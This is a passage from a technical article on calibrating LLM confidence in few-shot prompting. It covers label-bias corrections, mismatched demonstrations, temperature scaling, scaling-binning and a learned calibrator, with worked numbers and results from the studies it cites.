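$$P_{\text{corrected}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,D)\times\frac{t(y)}{b(y)}.$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, b(y) is the probability the model tends to give label y regardless of the input, and t(y) is the true share of questions with label y. Most methods assume that all labels are equally common, and these methods differ mainly in how they estimate b.

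| Correction | How it estimates the bias | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Predictions for empty inputs such as "N/A" | Accuracy |
| Generative calibration | Average prediction for 100 inputs that the model writes itself | F1 |
| In-context calibration | Predictions for each example when the others are in the prompt | F1 |
| Surprise calibration | A small trained network that reads how unexpected each example's label was | Accuracy |

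If a model gives "N/A" a 0.618 probability of "Positive", contextual calibration lowers a review's probability of "Positive" from 0.70 to 0.59. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* objects that models rarely see text like "N/A" in training and may have biases specific to it. Its method instead has the model write new reviews in the style of the examples, then averages the model's predictions for them. The researchers also tried estimating the true label shares instead of assuming they were equal, but the estimates were so unstable that performance fell sharply.

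In-context calibration was designed for the subject effect that Jang and colleagues found. It removes one example at a time and predicts that example's label from the others, once with the example's words in order and once with them shuffled. It then averages these predictions to estimate the bias. Surprise calibration suits prompts whose examples change with every question because it doesn't need extra model calls for each question, but it does need labelled data to train the network. With three examples, surprise calibration raised average accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

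These original tests didn't measure ECE. Dhar and colleagues later measured it for in-context calibration with random examples, and found that the method raised Phi's average ECE from 25.7 to 27.8 and lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. They left out the shuffled words, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since the same omission lowered GPT-J's F1 by only two points in the original study.

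Dhar and colleagues suggest that correcting for prompt bias can do harm when the examples are unrepresentative. Ten examples from a task with 60 labels are almost inevitably unrepresentative, and ECE rose most on that task, from 21.2 to 28.9. But the next largest rise was on the Amazon review task, which has only two labels, so a large number of labels can't fully explain the increases.

Dividing by the bias can also remove useful evidence. If a bank selects examples similar to a customer's question about a late card, most of them may have the label "card arrival". The model's preference for that label is then partly justified, and a correction that treats it as bias will lower the probability of the right answer.

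These corrections can't fix every kind of miscalibration either. A model that is right 75% of the time but gives 95% confidence to whichever label it chooses is overconfident by 20 points, even though it may have no label bias to remove. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) adds that adjusting only the label shares is a serious limitation in tasks with many classes, where a model can make persistent mistakes.

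### Easy examples and hard questions

People tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which changes in difficulty affected accuracy more directly than confidence. If a model behaves the same way, its accuracy might fall from 90% on questions like the examples to 60% on harder ones, while its confidence falls only from 90% to 80%. Testing calibration only on questions like the examples would miss this 20-point overconfidence.

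Easy examples may also cause overconfidence. *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* (2023) compared two versions of a method for choosing examples, one built around examples the model was already confident about and one around examples it found hard. At the stages shown for AGNews and SST-2, the harder examples lowered ECE from between 0.20 and 0.30 to about 0.1. The easier ones led to very confident predictions.

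The test questions were ordinary ones from the same datasets, so making the examples harder did not necessarily make them a closer match. Harder examples may have helped by making an overconfident model more cautious, and the same effect might have made an underconfident model's calibration worse.

The best difficulty level also depends on the model. *MedErrBench* (2026) compared easy, medium and hard examples for finding and correcting errors in Chinese medical texts. On most measures, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro did best with medium examples and Gemini 2.0 Flash with hard ones, while DeepSeek-V3 corrected errors best with easy ones. Doubao was the most confident model at every level. These comparisons don't include ECE, so they can't show which examples gave the best calibration.

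Difficulty matters most when the examples contain confidences. If the model copies a confidence of 90% from examples it usually gets right, and then answers harder questions it gets right 60% of the time, it will be 30 points too confident. Examples for P(True) have the same problem, because easy questions produce too large a share of "True" verdicts.

Graded examples can still help with new kinds of question, as they did for GPT-3 in experiments by Lin and colleagues. But the confidences in those examples varied widely, and a model can learn much less from a set of easy questions all marked 90%.

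Taking examples from the same dataset as the questions doesn't guarantee better stated confidence. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, the three examples made stated confidence on trivia slightly worse, even though they came from the trivia dataset's own training questions.

### Examples from another task

In *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2-13B sort sentences into six emotions. The examples in the prompt came from the same emotion dataset, from financial news labelled with three kinds of sentiment, or from a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

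The researchers ran each question with several example sets and computed two measures of uncertainty. The first is the average entropy of the answers within each set. The second is the extra entropy from pooling the answers of all the sets, which measures how much the answers vary from set to set. The table shows how well each measure separated wrong answers from right ones.

| AUROC for finding wrong answers | Emotion examples | Finance examples | Grammar examples |
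|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy within each set | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.671 |
| Disagreement between sets | 0.585 | 0.541 | 0.501 |

The ordinary entropy remained about as useful as before. Disagreement between example sets, already a weak signal, fell to chance with the grammar examples.

The mismatched examples also made the model less certain. Entropy distinguished mismatched prompts from matched ones with an AUROC of 0.935 for the finance examples and 0.941 for the grammar examples, meaning that a randomly chosen mismatched case had higher entropy than a matched one about 94% of the time. Some of the added uncertainty may come from the answer format, because the mismatched examples showed two or three labels and the question had six. Ling and colleagues don't report accuracy with these examples, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was justified.

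Missing labels were harder to detect. When the researchers removed two of the six emotions from the prompt, entropy identified sentences expressing those emotions with an AUROC of only 0.66 for the 7B model and 0.59 for the 13B model. A model may therefore give a fairly confident answer even when the prompt omits the right label.

Researchers can train small transformers on artificial data to study the effects of one change at a time. In most of these studies, the examples match the question, but both differ from the training data. These studies therefore test whether a model can adapt to an unfamiliar prompt, not whether examples can mislead it about the question.

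As described earlier, the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to predict a number and its uncertainty diverged from the Bayesian optimum when the noise changed a lot. The researchers also changed the inputs, for instance by enlarging or rotating them. Transformers trained on inputs of one fixed scale tend to perform poorly under such changes, but varying the scale between training sequences made the models much more robust.

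Models trained only on prompts with at least 45 examples did worse on prompts with fewer than 20, even without the positional encoding that had caused trouble on long prompts.

One possible remedy is to adjust the model's attention temperature, which controls how strongly a transformer concentrates on particular parts of its input. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) derived the temperature that minimizes a simplified transformer's prediction error after a change in the inputs, the task or the noise. They measured prediction error, not calibration, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

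### Checking for mismatch before deployment

Some checks need only a few hundred real questions, without labels:

1. Average the model's probability for each label. In the film-review example, the average probability of "Positive" would be 0.72 when the true share is 0.50. The share of "Positive" answers is a cruder version of this check. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, uses it to detect lopsided predictions but notes that it doesn't measure calibration.
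2. Predict each example's label from the others, and compare the model's confidence on these with its confidence on the real questions. A large difference suggests that the questions differ in subject or difficulty.
3. Mix the examples with real questions, hide the labels, and see whether a person or a simple classifier can tell which are which. If so, the features that give them away show what differs.
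4. Run the questions with several example sets, including one as close to the real questions as possible. A jump in entropy with the planned set is a warning, as in the emotion experiment.

These checks can't reveal a different labelling rule, because the inputs may look identical even if "urgent" means one thing in the examples and another to the people who will use the system. Labelling some real questions can reveal the difference, and it is the only direct test of calibration. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, small enough to notice a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

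That gap is more informative when computed separately for each answer the model gives. In the film-review example, the model is overconfident by 14 points on average, but it is overconfident by 23 points when it answers "Positive" and underconfident by 21 when it answers "Negative".

### When no matching examples exist

A known difference in label balance is the easiest mismatch to handle. If the model gives fraud an average probability of 50% on a representative sample in which 1% of messages are fraudulent, the correction formula can use those two figures directly. The correction assumes that the examples shifted only the base rate, so the results still need checking against some labelled messages.

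For other mismatches, a zero-shot prompt with clear label definitions is worth testing first. It avoids misleading examples, though the model's confidence may be poor for other reasons. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024) offers another option, in which the model compares the question with other unlabelled inputs before answering. Averaged over five datasets, the model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy when ordinary prompts with zero or ten examples were used. Comparison reduced this problem, and combining several comparisons improved calibration significantly.

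Examples from another field can still show the model how to work through a problem. *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) looks for such examples because experts who could write matching ones are often unavailable. Its method is meant to improve reasoning, so the effect on calibration still needs to be tested. Leaving stated confidences out of such examples would be safer, since a confidence level that fits one field may be badly wrong in another.

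Applying a confidence correction learned in one field to another is also risky. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors of confidence on models' internal activations in one field and tested them in others, such as factual recall, logic and mathematics. The improvements in calibration were highly inconsistent, and the researchers claim only that the predictors transfer within a field.

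If there are no labels, the model's confidence can at most help decide which answers people should check first. A system can start by sending every answer for review, which produces labelled questions of the right kind. Some of these can replace the borrowed examples, and the rest can test whether the confidence is good enough for some answers to skip review. A person should still check a random sample of the skipped answers. Otherwise all new labels would come from low-confidence answers, and nobody would notice if the high-confidence ones became less accurate.

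## Correcting confidence once the examples are fixed

After choosing the examples, a user can still correct the model's confidence. Recalibration fits a rule to labelled questions, such as lowering 90% confidence to 75%, and applies it to new ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the new questions resemble those used to fit the rule. With few-shot prompting, the prompt must also match the one used to fit the rule, because different examples can change how confidence relates to accuracy.

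### Temperature scaling

A model gives each label y a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before the conversion:

$$P_T(y)=\frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'}e^{z_{y'}/T}}\;\propto\;P(y)^{1/T}.$$

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) explains that a T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a T below 1 concentrates it. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The form on the right needs only the label probabilities, which is useful when a service doesn't provide logits.

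1. Run some labelled questions with the exact prompt and save the label probabilities.
2. Compute the negative log likelihood of the true labels for different values of T.
3. Keep the T with the lowest value and apply it to every new question.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-label questions with 90% confidence each and gets 75 right. The negative log likelihood is 0.655 at temperature T = 1, 0.562 at T = 2 and 0.576 at T = 3. The best value is T = 2, which takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. The same T also lowers 98% confidence to 87.5% and 60% to 55%.

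This correction can do harm with another prompt. In the invented case below, the model is overconfident with eight examples and underconfident with one.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Best T | After the other prompt's T | After one shared T (1.28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples | 90% | 75% | 2.00 | 97% | 85% |
| One example | 80% | 90% | 0.63 | 67% | 75% |

Applying each prompt's temperature to the other makes calibration worse on both. Fitting one temperature to equal numbers of answers from both prompts leaves the average gap between confidence and accuracy unchanged at 12.5 points.

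A temperature also can't undo a shift towards one label, like the one caused by the skewed film reviews in the previous section. Platt scaling can fix such a shift on a two-label task by rescaling the logit and adding an offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case with no offset. Unlike a temperature, an offset can change which label is more likely.

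### Scaling-binning

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the usual ECE understates the error left after temperature scaling, because confidences that are too high can cancel ones that are too low within the same bin. For an image classifier corrected with Platt scaling, the estimated error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

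Their alternative, scaling-binning, gives only a few distinct confidences, which makes the remaining error easier to measure. It divides the labelled questions into three parts:

1. **Fit a curve.** Use one part to fit a simple correction, such as Platt scaling or a temperature.
2. **Choose the bins.** Apply the correction to another part, and set the boundaries so that each bin holds equally many answers.
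3. **Average.** Apply the correction to the last part, and average the corrected confidences in each bin. Every new answer gets the average of its bin.

Suppose the curve is temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, and the corrected confidences of nine answers are 0.56, 0.60, 0.64, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94. Three bins of three answers each could have boundaries at 0.67 and 0.83. If the bin averages from the last part of the data are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the curve lowers a new answer's raw confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, which falls in the middle bin, so its final confidence is 0.75.

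Histogram binning, an older method, sets each answer's confidence to the share of correct answers in its bin, which is noisy when the bin is small. Scaling-binning first corrects the confidences with a fitted function, then gives each answer the average corrected confidence in its bin. The corrected confidences vary less, so scaling-binning needs fewer labelled questions. It loses some ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because all answers in a bin get the same confidence.

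### Three ways to fit LLaMA-2-7B

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA-2-7B, a base model, and fitted the corrections in three ways. They fitted one correction on zero-shot prompts and used it for every number of examples, fitted a separate one for each number of examples, or fitted one for each prompt.

| Average ECE over k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
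| No correction | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Temperature, one for all k | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Temperature, one per k | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Temperature, one per prompt | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Scaling-binning, one for all k | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.012 |
| Scaling-binning, one per k | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| Scaling-binning, one per prompt | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.014 |

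These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each k, and some differ from its printed averages. The largest difference is for one temperature per k on SST-2, where the printed average is 0.139 but the six results average 0.082.

The temperature fitted without examples worked poorly on prompts that included them. On CB, it lowered ECE from 0.125 to 0.015 with no examples, but only from 0.210 to 0.199 with eight. On AGNews, it improved calibration with no examples and worsened it at every other number of examples. Fitting a temperature to each prompt gave the best or joint best average of the three temperature strategies on every task, but one-shot ECE on SST-2 still fell only from 0.223 to 0.176. A single example shows only one label, so it may have caused a label shift that no temperature could remove.

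Scaling-binning did far better than one temperature per prompt on SST-2 and AGNews, but slightly worse on RTE. The binning step probably doesn't explain the gains, because averaging the confidences within a bin changes neither the bin's mean confidence nor its gap from accuracy. A more flexible curve is a likelier reason, but the paper describes the curve too briefly to confirm this.

The very low ECEs should also be reported with a measure of discrimination. Zhang and colleagues don't report a Brier score or AUROC after correction, so confidence scores with an ECE of 0.010 might still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

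### The demonstrations as a small validation set

Fitting a correction for each prompt is impractical when a system picks new examples for every question. But those examples are already labelled, so comparing the model's prediction for each one with its true label shows how far to trust the model's confidence. Dhar and colleagues use this comparison in two versions of temperature scaling. One uses the single-pass predictions described in the section on testing. In the other, the model predicts each example's label from about half of the remaining examples, chosen at random.

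Both versions fit T to very few predictions. If the model gets every demonstration right, a lower T always improves the likelihood, so the search ends at its lower limit, which Dhar and colleagues set at 0.01. At that temperature, a confidence of 60% in one of two labels becomes practically 100%. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get every demonstration right in 33% of prompts with five demonstrations and 11% of prompts with ten.

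Dhar and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer, Calibformer, to judge the evidence in light of experience with other tasks. It has 0.61 million parameters and doesn't read any of the text. At each demonstration and at the final question, it receives five numbers. Suppose the model has just given the last demonstration's true label a probability of 0.30 and chosen the wrong one, and now gives its two likeliest labels 0.85 and 0.10:

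- the probability of the most likely label (0.85)
- the probability of the second most likely label (0.10)
- whether the previous prediction was right (0 for no)
- the probability the model gave the previous true label (0.30)
- the squared error on that label, (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

The calibrator uses the whole sequence to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the final question is right. It then finds the temperature that makes the top label's probability equal to this estimate, and uses the same temperature to rescale the probabilities of the other labels.

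The training data came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on ten classification tasks, with 20 demonstrations per prompt. These models tended to be overconfident in similar ways, so the researchers added variety by randomly softening some predictions and replacing some true labels with ones drawn from the model's own probabilities. They also ignored the calibrator's errors at the first five positions, so that it would learn to rely on the model's record in the prompt.

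They tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. Qwen3.5-9B is related to one of the training models, but the other three come from developers with no model in the training set. The table gives averages for randomly drawn examples, and ECE is on a scale of 0 to 100. The temperature comes from the single-pass version. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all labels, so it can reach 2.

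| | ECE: uncorrected | Temperature | Calibrator | Brier: uncorrected | Temperature | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 0.646 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.298 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.223 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the error for Phi and Gemma. For Qwen and Gemini it lowered ECE but worsened the Brier score, perhaps because the temperatures were fitted to a handful of predictions and were therefore noisy. The calibrator improved both scores for all four models. The other two baselines were tested only on Phi. Averaging over five orders of the examples lowered ECE to 21.4, and the label-bias correction raised it, as described in the previous section.

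The calibrator did not always give the lowest ECE. On When2Call, the tool-use task, Phi's ECE was 13.1 with the calibrator and 11.6 with temperature scaling. Any correction can also make confidence slightly worse when it is already good. On the Amazon review task, Qwen's ECE rose from 4.9 before correction to 5.4 with the calibrator and 7.0 with temperature scaling.

Much simpler versions did almost as well. Averaged over the three open models, ECE was 5.41 with all five inputs and 5.47 with only the top probability and the record of right and wrong predictions. A logistic regression on a summary of the demonstrations had an ECE of 5.74. So the advantage over a fitted temperature probably comes mostly from training on many tasks rather than from the transformer.

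If a service gives no probabilities for text inside the prompt, the calibrator needs an extra call for each demonstration. With a fixed prompt, the user can make these calls once and reuse the results, because the predictions on the demonstrations don't depend on the final question.

### Why temperature scaling seemed to fail in 2023 and work in 2026

Zhang and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling could not fix few-shot miscalibration, while Dhar and colleagues call it a strong baseline. Their results differ much less in the error left after correction. Per-prompt temperatures left LLaMA-2-7B with an average ECE of 0.077 to 0.087 on three of the four tasks, and the three open models in Dhar and colleagues' study ended at 0.073 to 0.091. The starting errors were very different. Phi and Gemma had far more error to remove, while Qwen3.5-9B went from 0.102 to 0.073, much like LLaMA-2-7B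 on SST-2. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different tasks and versions of ECE.

The remaining task, CB, may have had too few examples to measure calibration well. The LLaMA models' zero-shot accuracies of 0.482, 0.554 and 0.500 correspond to 27, 31 and 28 correct answers out of 56. With 56 answers spread over six bins at around 65% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.12.

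Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident probably matters as well. Dhar and colleagues describe current models as generally overconfident, which a temperature above 1 can correct. But base models can be underconfident. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B with one example had 95.8% accuracy on SST-2 and an ECE of 0.133. The bound in the section on testing implies that it was underconfident by at least 5 points. A temperature below 1 can correct underconfidence, but a correction shared between prompts fails if the model is overconfident with some and underconfident with others.

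*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a study of models built to choose from listed options, found both overconfidence and underconfidence without using demonstrations. It reports that temperature scaling raised a benchmark score by 10.0 points for Gemma 4 12B and 6.7 points for Gemma 4 31B. For Qwen models that the researchers had trained themselves, many fitted temperatures were below 1. These did not always transfer well to the benchmark's questions, so the researchers replaced any value below 1 with 1. This guards against making a model overconfident, but it also prevents temperature scaling from correcting underconfidence caused by a prompt.

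Instruction tuning could explain why the newer models' errors were easier to correct. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested Flan-T5, an older instruction-tuned model, with three examples. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.474 to 0.080 on Manifestos, which sorts political sentences into eight topics, and from 0.273 to 0.068 on hate speech. A model's age therefore doesn't fully explain how easily its errors can be corrected.

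These figures may be unreliable, though. The same paper reports an ECE of 0.915 for Flan-T5 on SST-2. With accuracy at 95%, an ECE that high would require an average confidence below 15%, yet the reported log likelihood implies that the model typically gave the right label a probability of about 87%. A cleaner test would use the same prompts and questions to fit temperatures for LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version.

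### Averaging over examples and orders

Another way to correct confidence is to run the same question with several example sets, or with the same examples in several orders, and average the probabilities. This needs no labelled data beyond the examples. If two runs give "Positive" 95% and a third gives it 5%, the average is 65%. Averaging lowers confidence when the runs disagree, but it doesn't help when every prompt produces the same wrong answer with high confidence.

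Li and colleagues compared the mean with a rule that takes each label's highest probability from any run and rescales these values to sum to one. In the example above, each label's highest probability is 95%, so the rule assigns 50% to each.

| ECE, Flan-T5 with three examples | Manifestos | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.476 | 0.271 |
| Different examples, mean | 0.465 | 0.267 |
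| Different examples, highest | 0.415 | 0.233 |
| Different examples and instructions, highest | 0.193 | 0.160 |

Changing the examples alone helped little. Changing the instructions as well helped much more, but on Manifestos it also lowered F1 from 13.0 to 11.2. The rule based on the highest probabilities flattens the prediction whenever runs disagree, which helps an overconfident model but would hurt an underconfident one. Temperature scaling reached a lower ECE on both tasks, though it needed labelled data. The two methods can also be combined by fitting a temperature to the averaged probabilities.

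### Where a correction can go wrong

Wrong labels in the demonstrations distort any confidence correction fitted to those labels. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer, is right 95% of the time on new questions, and correctly predicts all ten demonstrations. If two of those demonstrations have wrong labels, the model appears to be right only 80% of the time. The fitted temperature is 2.1, which lowers its confidence to 80%. The opposite happens if the model labelled the demonstrations itself, because its predictions will match its own wrong labels and make it look more accurate than it is.

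Unrepresentative examples cause a similar problem. If a model easily predicts ten clear-cut demonstrations, the correction cannot account for the model's difficulty with ambiguous questions. Dhar and colleagues did not test the calibrator on this kind of mismatch.

The data used for a separate fit can also be unrepresentative. When Li and colleagues fitted a temperature on a batch of Manifestos sentences with unbalanced labels, ECE rose to 0.933. The value was the same in all four of their set-ups, which suggests that either the fit failed completely or the measurement was faulty, so it is unclear how much the unbalanced labels harmed calibration.

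A corrected confidence can also be well calibrated without being useful. On WildGuard, a task of sorting prompts into 15 safety categories, Phi was right only 26% of the time with random examples. The calibrator cut its ECE from 46.5 to 9.3 but couldn't make the answers more accurate. The Brier score was still 0.892, only slightly better than the 0.933 from giving every category the same probability. On two-label tasks, temperature scaling also doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve AUROC.

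The calibrator doesn't suit open-ended answers, which lack the fixed list of labels and the clear verdict on each prediction that it requires. Users can still fit a temperature if they have a way to mark answers as right or wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) does this for question answering, fitting a separate temperature for each model and dataset. It uses the same four or ten demonstrations for fitting and testing, which avoids the mismatch between prompts.

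For stated confidence, the user can treat the number as the probability that the answer is right and apply the same formula to its odds. No temperature can lower a stated 100%, because its odds are infinite. The user has to either change it to something like 99% first or use bins, which can replace "100%" with the accuracy measured on the labelled answers.
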